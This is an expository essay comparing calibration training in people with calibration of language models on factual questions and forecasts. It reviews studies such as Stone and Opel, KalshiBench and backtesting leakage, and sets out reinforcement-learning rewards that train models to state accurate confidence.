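Trainees who see their own results may learn something different from trainees who study the subject. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared the two kinds of training in 84 students who knew little about art history. The students saw 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Half the slides were hard and half easy, based on an earlier test on other students.

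For the next 45 minutes, three randomly assigned groups did different things. People in the first group received their own calibration graphs and a few minutes of individual advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. The second group heard a lecture on the art of each period, and the third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. The table shows the percentage they got right and their mean confidence, which is calculated from Stone and Opel's published accuracy and overconfidence figures.

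| | Right, before | Right, after | Confidence, before | Confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides, calibration feedback | 56.2 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 68.9 |
| Hard slides, lecture | 57.0 | 71.4 | 74.6 | 89.8 |
| Hard slides, neither | 58.2 | 60.4 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| Easy slides, calibration feedback | 72.6 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 72.4 |
| Easy slides, lecture | 73.9 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 92.3 |
| Easy slides, neither | 74.8 | 79.4 | 79.7 | 81.7 |

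Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides from 19 points to 11 but didn't improve discrimination. The lecture on art improved discrimination, but people overestimated how much they had learned. They remained as overconfident as before on the hard slides, and their overconfidence on the easy ones rose from 4 points to 11. Stone and Opel concluded that calibration and discrimination are separate skills that need separate training.

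The confidence figures also suggest that calibration feedback taught people only a crude adjustment, which was to lower their confidence by about the same amount whether the slides were hard or easy. Before training, the feedback group had been overconfident by 19 points on the hard slides and only 4 on the easy ones, so the hard slides needed a much larger cut. Compared with the group that received neither kind of training, the feedback group lowered its confidence by about 6 points on both sets, which left it slightly underconfident on the easy slides.

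### From trivia to eyewitness memory and petroleum engineering

Stone and Opel trained and tested people on the same subject, whereas B. H. Bornstein and D. J. Zickafoose (1999) trained people on general-knowledge questions and then tested their eyewitness memory. According to *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019), the training reduced overconfidence in eyewitness memory but did not improve discrimination or calibration in the wider sense.

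A uniform cut in confidence can reduce overconfidence while leaving calibration unchanged. Suppose a witness says 60% for half of their answers and gets 65% of those right, and says 90% for the other half and gets 70% right. They are overconfident by 7.5 points on average, and their ECE is 0.125. If they lower every confidence rating by 7.5 points, they will say 52.5% for the answers they get right 65% of the time, and 82.5% for those they get right 70% of the time. Their average overconfidence will be zero, but their ECE will still be 0.125.

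Babadimas and colleagues ran a more direct test of whether general training carries over to a specialist subject, using 54 students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering. Participants answered each question with a range that they were 80% sure contained the true value, so a well-calibrated person's ranges should contain the true value about 80% of the time. The first test had 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. The researchers then divided participants into two groups with similar scores and emailed one group a document with their personal results, an explanation of overconfidence and advice to give wider ranges. Both groups then took a second general-knowledge test and a petroleum engineering test, each with 20 questions.

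The trained group's ranges contained the true value 42% of the time before training and about 60% afterwards, still far from 80%. On the petroleum questions, their ranges contained it 50% of the time. Whether this counts as transfer depends on the comparison. The trained group did 8 points better on petroleum than on their first trivia test, which would mean a bit less than half of the gain carried over. But they did no better on petroleum than the untrained group, whose ranges contained the true value about half the time on all three tests.

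The comparison with the untrained group is better because it allows for the possibility that petroleum students find petroleum questions easier. But the researchers moved two people who failed a quiz on the training document into the untrained group, which undermines the matching. With 25 people in one group and 29 in the other, the study could also easily have missed a modest benefit. Babadimas and colleagues concluded that any transfer was well short of complete. They suggested that participants may not have realised that the lesson applied to their own subject, and that telling them so might help.

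Both experiments test whether training carries over to a new subject, but neither tests forecasting, since a witness's memory and the stiffness of sandstone are both matters of settled fact. Carrying over from one factual subject to another is presumably easier than carrying over from facts to forecasts.

### Subtracting ten points from everything

The simplest explanation for what transfer there has been is the one raised earlier, a blanket cut in confidence. Its effect on a Brier score is easy to work out. If someone subtracts $c$ from every stated probability of being right, then expanding the square gives

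$$\text{change in Brier} = c^2 - 2c \times (\bar f - \bar d)$$

where $\bar f-\bar d$ is their overconfidence before the cut. The score improves only if they were overconfident by more than half the size of the cut. Here is what happens to someone who comes out of trivia training with a habit of subtracting 10 points.

| | Overconfidence before (points) | Overconfidence after (points) | Change in Brier score |
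|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 15 | 5 | −0.020 |
| Hard forecasts | 10 | 0 | −0.010 |
| Forecasts with little overconfidence | 3 | −7 | +0.004 |
| Easy forecasts | −5 | −15 | +0.020 |

Overconfidence in the first row is about the same as among the UK adults in Egan's survey, and in the third row it is about the same as among the Good Judgment Project's forecasters. So a cut in confidence that helps the typical trivia player would have made the typical tournament forecaster slightly worse.

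Five practice questions can be enough to reduce overconfidence, even though they can't teach people much about judging evidence. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment in which Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Participants who then learned the right answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who didn't were overconfident.

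The best test of this explanation is Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), in which 70 Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial online course from Hubbard Decision Research. The course lasts three to four hours and uses general-knowledge questions, with feedback after each test. It also teaches two techniques for checking one's confidence. In one, trainees imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. They should lower their confidence if they prefer the wheel and raise it if they prefer to bet on their answer. In the other, they assume their answer is wrong and try to explain why.

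Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions comparing the populations of two cities, and gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 other cities. The course greatly reduced their overconfidence on the ranges but increased their underconfidence on the true-or-false questions. Averaged over the two tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but opposite errors partly cancel in that average. The figures imply that after the course the analysts were still overconfident by at least 14 points on the ranges and underconfident by at least 12 on the true-or-false questions.

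If the course had made analysts better at judging their own knowledge, their confidence on the true-or-false questions should have risen. The analysts who improved more on one task also didn't tend to improve more on the other (the correlation was −0.06). Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had lowered analysts' confidence without making them better at monitoring what they knew. They had no untrained comparison group, so taking the test twice might explain some of the change, but it would be odd for that alone to lower confidence on both tasks.

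Lowering confidence in every forecast is still worthwhile if most of a person's forecasts are overconfident. But they first have to know this, and they can't learn it from a trivia test.

### Hubbard's evidence

Hubbard makes a much stronger claim for his training. In a 2016 book with Richard Seiersen, he reports that he has trained well over 1,000 people in half-day workshops and that 80% of them were ideally calibrated by the fifth test. The book's answer to whether this carries over to real uncertainties is "an unequivocal yes".

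Hubbard's main evidence is an experiment from 1997. He trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, a firm that sold research on the computer industry, and then gave them 20 statements about what would happen by 1 June, such as whether Intel would release a certain chip. They marked each one true or false and said how confident they were. Sixteen of the firm's clients, all chief information officers, judged the same statements without any training. The analysts were close to perfectly calibrated, while the clients were very overconfident.

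This does at least look at real forecasts made after a training course. But Hubbard didn't assign people to training at random, and the analysts followed the computer industry for a living. Suppose both groups were 75% confident on average, but the analysts got 75% right and the clients got 60%. The analysts would then look perfectly calibrated and the clients 15 points overconfident, even if the training had done nothing. Testing the analysts before the course would have helped rule this out.

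Supporters of calibration training also cite other studies, but sceptics have objected, largely correctly, that these studies train and test people within one domain. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people on trivia and mostly measured the gains on trivia. Geologists at the oil company Shell found oil at fewer than a fifth of the sites to which they had given a 40% chance. Shell trained them on old wells from its files, telling them after each set of estimates what the drilling had found, and their estimates for new wells reportedly became accurate. That improvement is impressive, but both the training and the later predictions were about oil wells.

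*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) also used forecasts, with participants predicting 55 football games in each of four sessions. According to Stone and Opel, feedback on calibration made people better calibrated, mainly by reducing overconfidence. So people can learn calibration from feedback on forecasts, but this doesn't show that feedback on trivia would work too.

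### An hour of lessons in forecasting

The strongest evidence that brief training improves real forecasts comes from lessons in how to forecast. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed four years of the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training. The training, described earlier, took less than an hour and covered topics such as base rates and averaging.

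Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 12% better than untrained ones, depending on the year. In the first year, for example, the averages were 0.38 and 0.42. (Chang and colleagues used the original version of the score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the usual one, so these correspond to roughly 0.19 and 0.21.)

Lower overconfidence can explain only a small part of this improvement. Removing all 6 points of overconfidence would improve the usual Brier score by 0.0036, but the gain in the first year was about 0.02. Most of the gain must have come from better discrimination, or from fixing errors in opposite directions that cancel out in the average. Looking up how often ceasefires last is a plausible way to do either, but practising on trivia, such as guessing the populations of cities, doesn't teach people to do that.

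The evidence is weaker for people new to the tournament. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 trained and 199 untrained forecasters who joined in the second, third or fourth year, and found no statistically significant effect of training on accuracy. That sample is smaller than the full tournament, though, and Chang and colleagues' own figures for newcomers point towards a benefit from training in all three years. In another tournament, reported in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), people randomly assigned to about half an hour of training became a little over half a standard deviation more accurate than people who read popular articles about forecasting.

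### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign people to practise on trivia or not, then score their forecasts of real events. The closest study is *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Some had used a more challenging version of a generic training app, which took less than 30 minutes. The researchers compared students with similar characteristics and found that the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores.

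This is better evidence for transfer than Hubbard's, since the training was generic and the forecasts were real. But the effect was modest enough that Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it only a proof of concept, and the generic training may not have been trivia training. The average improvement could also have come from students lowering their confidence in every forecast. College football would be a good test of this, because some games are close and others are one-sided. Students who had learned to judge their own uncertainty would become less confident about the close games but not about the one-sided ones.

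## Are language models as well calibrated about the future as about facts?

The experiment that nobody has run on people should be much easier to run on language models. A model can answer a thousand trivia questions and make a thousand forecasts in an afternoon, while people might get bored or drop out. Researchers have measured models' calibration on both kinds of question, but mostly in separate studies, with different models and different ways of asking for a probability.

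### Getting a probability out of a model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can read these probabilities directly without asking the model to state them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this with a series of models built at the AI company Anthropic. They had a model answer a question, then showed it its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigned to "(A)" as the next token is called P(True).

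Even on factual questions, calibration depended heavily on the question's format. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the options were listed with letters beside them. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because the model chose that option too rarely. P(True), the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true, was poorly calibrated and tended to stay close to 50% when the prompt contained no examples. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated.

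Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, the probability that they would get a question right. The researchers called this probability P(IK), for "I know". To produce the training data, they had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the target P(IK) for that question was about 67%. The model then learned to predict these proportions from the questions alone.

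P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but it was often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low, on arithmetic, programming and story completion. On arithmetic, a model trained only on trivia could still distinguish the sums it could do from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 for a model whose training had included arithmetic. All of these tasks had settled answers, so the study shows that calibration can fail to carry over even from one kind of factual question to another.

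People who use chatbots rarely see token probabilities, so most recent studies ask the model to write down its confidence as a number. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its written confidence isn't, or the reverse. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses a third measure, which is to ask the same question 50 times and count how many of the answers agree. A comparison of calibration on facts and forecasts therefore needs to use the same measure for both.

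### Factual calibration in 2026

Models' written confidence looks a lot like people's. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on several sets of factual and reasoning questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident by 9 points, almost the same as the 8.6 points for the people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 study.

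The models also showed a hard-easy effect. They were underconfident on easy science trivia and overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues told models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real probability from US life tables. On average, the models gave 34% for the 1-year range, when the real probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, when it was 92%. Their confidence rose by about 0.56 points for every point of accuracy, compared with 0.37 for the untrained people who took Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 500-question test.

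The lifespan questions resemble forecasts, because even someone who had memorized the life tables would often guess wrong. The best possible guesses would have been right only 57% of the time. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were still very well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 (the other six averaged 0.150). So models can be well calibrated about outcomes that nobody could know, at least when the relevant statistics are published, but elections have no equivalent of life tables.

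ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had Brier scores of 0.103, while five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing and always saying 25%. The study also reports overconfidence separately. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst model, was severely overconfident on two of them.

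One of the four types is about as close to a forecast as a factual question can get. An example is what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026, which was already settled but which the models had almost certainly never seen. The better models usually stated about 25% confidence and guessed right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Lacking the answer therefore doesn't by itself make a model overconfident. But it is obvious that the kiosk question can only be guessed at, and that with four options the number to give is 25%, whereas neither is obvious for a question about next month's inflation figure.

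Newer models can still be very overconfident about facts. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies as question-answering agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. On one set of 123 such answers, its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Across the six companies, models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. Factual calibration therefore varies too much between models and question sets for any single figure to be the standard for judging their forecasts.

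### Making a future for a model

Researchers can test a model's forecasts on events that haven't happened yet and wait for the results, or they can use events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. The second method, called backtesting, gives results immediately, but it works only if no information about the outcomes has reached the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways such information gets through.

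The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher backtests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of flaw. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because the news is mostly about things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts.

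Search engines also leak information about outcomes. Many forecasting systems let the model search for articles published before a certain date, but pages change after publication and search engines often get dates wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and allowed only results from before October 2024. They still got a page, supposedly from January, that highlighted the prize.

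Stated cutoffs aren't reliable either. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model's default answer was that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, the model answered with the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

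A little leakage can improve a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull towards the true outcome. If $P_0$ is the forecast that the model would make honestly, $Y$ is the outcome and $w$ is the strength of the pull, then the leaked forecast is

$$P = (1-w)P_0 + wY$$

If leakage moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the actual outcome, the forecast's distance from the outcome is multiplied by $1-w$ and its Brier score by $(1-w)^2$. For example, if a model would give 60% without leakage to something that then happens, its score would be 0.16. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the truth, it becomes 80% and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

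Leakage can make calibration look better or worse. Suppose a model always states 85% confidence but would be right only 70% of the time without leakage. If it has picked up the answers to half of the questions it would have got wrong, it will be right 85% of the time and look perfectly calibrated. Now suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives a 70% probability to each event in a set, and 70% of them happen. If leakage moves every forecast halfway to the truth, the model will give 85% to the events that happen and 35% to those that don't. Its Brier score will be much better, but its ECE will rise from 0 to 0.21, because all of the events given 85% happened and none of those given 35% did.

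The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, and four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier ones. This is probably because a model knows more about the world near its cutoff, which legitimately helps it forecast the following months. With better methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage around the cutoff in five models that had looked suspicious. Leakage therefore doesn't spoil every backtest, but questions about events that haven't happened yet are safer.

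### Chatbots on football, films and trivia

The most direct comparison so far is *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), which gave people and chatbots two live forecasting tasks and three tasks with settled answers. They forecast the winners of American football games later in the week and of nine Academy Awards the next day. The other tasks were recognising 20 sketches and answering 22 trivia questions and 30 questions about a university that the researchers didn't name, such as which of two sports teams had the higher grades.

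After each task, the participants estimated how many questions they had got right. The table shows the average estimate minus the number they got right, as a percentage of the questions. A positive number means overconfidence.

| | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football games | −2 | 1 | 9 |
| Academy Awards | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Sketches | 2 | 18 | 67 |
| Trivia | −8 | 15 | 30 |
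| University facts | 4 | 22 | 12 |

The two chatbots were much less overconfident about the future than about facts, while people showed no clear difference. Difficulty can't explain the gap for ChatGPT. It got 66% of the football games and 63% of the trivia questions right, but was overconfident by 1 point on the games and 15 points on the trivia.

The chatbots changed between tasks because Cash and colleagues used whatever version was free at the time, which was GPT-3.5 for both forecasting tasks, GPT-4 for the sketches, and GPT-4o for the trivia and university questions. The gap between facts and forecasts could simply be due to the newer models being better calibrated. The chatbots also got helpful information for the forecasts, such as each team's results that season, while the researchers had designed the trivia questions to be hard to look up.

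The forecasting results also rest on few outcomes. ChatGPT estimated its football score only nine times, once a week. Gemini's perfect result on the Academy Awards comes from 15 attempts at the same nine awards, so a surprise in one category could have added an error to most of the attempts.

Discrimination was about as poor on football as on trivia. Cash and colleagues measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative. On football, people scored 0.52, ChatGPT 0.55 and Bard 0.60. On trivia, people scored 0.50, ChatGPT 0.57 and Gemini, Bard's successor, 0.62.

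In the three tasks with settled answers, participants also predicted their scores after a short practice round, before starting the task. People's estimates tended to improve with experience. On the sketches, for example, their average error fell from 2.95 to 2.36 sketches, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Gemini predicted that it would recognise 10 of the 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised 14.

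Anthropic's Claude models, which took part only in the last two tasks, did better. On trivia, both Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku estimated their scores more accurately after the test than before it. On the university questions, Haiku's estimates again improved afterwards, but Sonnet's got slightly worse. When a model is asked therefore affects how calibrated it seems, and a study that asks for confidence before a trivia test but after a set of forecasts could find a difference caused only by the timing.

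### What KalshiBench measured

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports much worse calibration on forecasts. Its test, KalshiBench, uses 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. All the questions closed after 1 October 2025, the latest cutoff Nel gives for the five models tested. The reported ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh, a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length. Most of the 0.395, a very high error, seems to come from a misunderstanding about what the model's number meant.

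Models had to answer yes or no and then give their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". A model that is 90% sure something won't happen should therefore answer "no" and write 10. But the prompt also included the instruction that if they were 70% confident, they should be correct about 70% of the time, which suggests confidence in one's own answer. A model that reads it this way will answer "no" and write 90. The scoring treats this as a 90% forecast that the event will happen. If it doesn't happen, the model was right but gets a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01.

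GPT-5.2 appears to have done this almost every time. It answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%. Nel's calibration table groups forecasts by stated probability. In its "accuracy" column, GPT-5.2's groups add up to 121 correct forecasts out of 300 (40%), and exactly 121 questions resolved yes. But the model's yes-or-no answers were right 196 times (65.3%).

The paper's figures for confident errors support this explanation. In the calibration table, GPT-5.2 was right 34% of the time when it stated 90% or more. But Nel also reports that its yes-or-no answers were wrong only 28% of the time when its confidence was above 90%.

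The paper's average confidence figures largely avoid the problem. Judging by the grouped data, they count both 10% and 90% as 90% confidence, which is right whichever way the model understood the question. The last column shows average confidence minus accuracy, which is a fairer measure of overconfidence.

| | "No" answers | Probabilities under 50% | Reported ECE | Mean confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
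|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

Claude's two counts nearly match, so it mostly gave the number the prompt asked for, and its reported ECE is probably about right. The other four models seem to have mixed the two meanings to different degrees. They were still overconfident, but by 9 to 16 points rather than the 28 to 40 their ECEs suggest.

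The mistake also affects Nel's finding that only Claude beat a forecaster who always states the base rate. GPT-5.2's reported Brier score is 0.433. If each number it gave was really its confidence in its answer, its score would be roughly 0.25 by Yates's breakdown of the Brier score, compared with 0.24 for the base-rate forecaster. So GPT-5.2 probably did about as well as someone who knew only that 40% of such questions resolve yes.

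With 300 questions, chance moves the proportion of right answers by about 2.7 points either way, so it might explain Claude's 4.5 points of overconfidence. It can't explain GPT-5.2's 15 points unless many of the outcomes were linked. The questions covered only 46 days, and two of the models had cutoffs in October 2025, so the test didn't leave the gap that Paleka and colleagues recommend. But the models don't appear to have been exposed to many of the results, since they scored only 64 to 69% and always answering "no" would have scored 60%.

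### Some futures are harder than others

A model's calibration can also vary by type of forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a small model specialised in forecasting. On the main test, its written probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, and they were roughly right below 50% but too high above it. Forecasts it gave a 93% probability were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% were right only 44% of the time. The ECE was 0.089 on questions drawn from the broadcaster Sky Sports but 0.178 on questions from the news organisation Al Jazeera.

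The same study trained a probe, a simple program that estimates the chance of a right answer from the model's internal activations. The probe was better calibrated than the model's written probabilities on every source, but it too was about twice as far off on Al Jazeera (0.140) as on Sky Sports (0.064). The way the model put its confidence into words therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between sources.

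KalshiBench breaks down Claude Opus 4.5's results by topic, but it gives only accuracy and Brier scores, and the number of questions per topic is small. On 19 questions about "mentions", which are typically bets on whether someone will say a particular word in public, Claude was right 53% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.357. A score that bad at that accuracy implies an average confidence of about 85%, though a few misread probabilities could have made the score worse. On 11 questions about cryptocurrencies, Claude was right only 36% of the time but had a better Brier score, 0.240, which is possible only if most of its probabilities were near 50%. Claude seems to have been badly overconfident about mentions but suitably unsure about cryptocurrencies.

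If calibration can differ this much between two kinds of forecast, a single score on factual questions can't predict both. A model's record on other questions about world news would be a better guide to how reliable its forecasts about wars are than its calibration on trivia, and its record on sport might be little help.

### Level with the best human forecasters

Models have become far better forecasters since these studies began. ForecastBench is a benchmark that keeps adding questions about future events. As Nel notes, its creators reported in 2024 that expert human forecasters were significantly better than the best models. By July 2026, its results suggested that the best models were probably as good as superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for its most accurate volunteers. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of that project, has objected to the claim.

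The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters in a series called FutureEval. In summer 2026, the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question on the platform's scoring scale, a difference indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). This result is not evidence of a human advantage, though it doesn't prove that the two sides are equally good.

Both comparisons score overall accuracy, so nearly equal scores could hide a difference in calibration, as with the students in Beijing and Michigan. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses Murphy's formula to compare an agent with a betting market. If the market is well calibrated, the agent's lead over it equals the agent's advantage in discrimination minus the agent's calibration error. An agent that gains 0.03 from better discrimination and loses 0.02 to overconfidence still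 beats the market by 0.01, even though the market is better calibrated.

More studies are starting to report the parts of the Brier score separately. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), for instance, does this for models' forecasts on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, across nine subject areas, and examines how the parts vary with the time between the model's training cutoff and the event.

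### The same models on equally hard questions

No study seems to have compared the same recent models' calibration on factual and forecasting questions of matched difficulty. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) comes closest. It scored Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on recall and forecasting in each subject. On questions about companies, the models' Brier scores for recall ranged from 0.094 to 0.151, but their forecasting errors, on the study's own measure, ranged only from 0.113 to 0.116. On climate, the models' recall was worse on average than on companies or commodities, but their forecasting errors were smaller. Recall was thus a poor guide to forecasting in these subjects. However, these overall scores do not measure calibration.

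Results from separate studies allow a rough comparison. The five models in KalshiBench were right on 66% of forecasts on average and overconfident by 11 points. The 11 models in Michael and colleagues' study were right on 79% of factual questions and overconfident by 9 points. The forecasts were harder, so we would expect somewhat more overconfidence on them. If confidence falls by 0.56 points for every point that accuracy falls, as it did on the lifespan questions, the 11 models would be overconfident by about 15 points on factual questions as hard as the forecasts. The KalshiBench models did slightly better. The studies used different models, prompts and subjects, so this estimate could easily be wrong by several points, but it gives no reason to think that models are more overconfident about the future than about equally hard facts.

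Differences between companies' models may also carry over from trivia to forecasts. Claude models were the least overconfident in KalshiBench and underconfident in *ConfidenceBench*, and Claude Sonnet was underconfident on Cash and colleagues' trivia. OpenAI's models were overconfident by about 15 points on both that trivia and KalshiBench. But the model versions differ in every case, and Claude Haiku was overconfident by 11 points on the university questions, so this is weak evidence that a particular model's trivia score predicts its calibration on forecasts.

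A much better test could use Nel's full collection of 1,531 Kalshi questions, which goes back to September 2021. For a model with a cutoff in early 2025, most of the older questions are about settled facts and the newest are forecasts, but the format and much of the subject matter are the same. Researchers could use another model with the same cutoff to pick older questions that are as hard to recall as the new ones are to predict. They would also need to ask each model plainly for its confidence in its own answer.

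## When a model is trained to be calibrated on one kind of question, does it become calibrated on others?

In the experiments on people, participants who practised on trivia for a few hours mostly learned to lower their confidence. A language model can practise on tens of thousands of questions, so it might learn something subtler. Several research groups have trained models to be calibrated on one subject and then tested them on others. Calibration usually improved on the new subjects too, but the size of the improvement varied widely.

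### A reward for stating the right number

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, a grader scores each response, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, the training doesn't correct the model when its stated confidence is too high.

Training of this kind can even make calibration worse on subjects the model wasn't trained on. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two Cohere models on mathematics problems, one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 30 billion. When rewarded only for correct answers, both models became worse calibrated on all three sets of non-mathematical questions in the study. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, the smaller model's ECE rose from 0.419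 to 0.609, although it got slightly more questions right.

To train calibration, researchers have the model state a probability $q$ that its answer is right, and make the reward depend on it:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-(q-1)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The average reward is then

$$p\,\bigl[1-(q-1)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

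Once the model has chosen an answer, $p$ is fixed, and $(q-p)^2$ is smallest when $q=p$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, saying 70% earns 0.49 on average, saying 90% earns 0.45, and saying 100% earns 0.40.

The $p^2$ also gives the model an incentive to find good answers. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, a model could get the maximum reward by answering every question with nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

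Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same reward by asking when a model should answer and when it should say that it doesn't know. A user might want an answer only if its chance of being right, $p$, is above some threshold $t$. The model scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for declining to answer. Answering earns $2p-1$ on average, so the model should answer whenever $p$ is above $t$. If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ is above the threshold, its average score over all users is $2q-q^2$ when its answer is right and $-q^2$ when it is wrong, which is the reward above. A model that states its true chance of being right therefore serves users with high and low thresholds equally well.

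Wu and colleagues first tried putting the threshold in the prompt, but the model refused about equally often whatever the threshold was.

### Trained on the news, tested on facts

The main experiment involving forecasts is in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. Other language models wrote questions from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, then discarded any that were ambiguous, had numerical answers or gave the answer away. This left 52,183, such as which US state would be the first to require the Ten Commandments in public classrooms. The researchers added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. During training, the prompt included up to five excerpts from articles published at least a month before the outcome.

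Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. When they rewarded only right answers, the model's score on the formula above fell below zero, which is worse than if it had always stated 0% confidence. Using the formula as the reward worked much better but discouraged guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, and a model trained this way answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. The researchers therefore added a point for each right answer. This raises the same guess's average reward to 0.11 without changing which stated confidence earns the most, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

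One of the paper's examples is the question of which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. The correct answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence. Partway through training, it gave the same answer with 60% confidence, because its reasoning now included Canada and Mexico as possibilities. Later it answered China with only 30% confidence. The model never answered correctly, but its penalty fell from 0.72 to 0.09.

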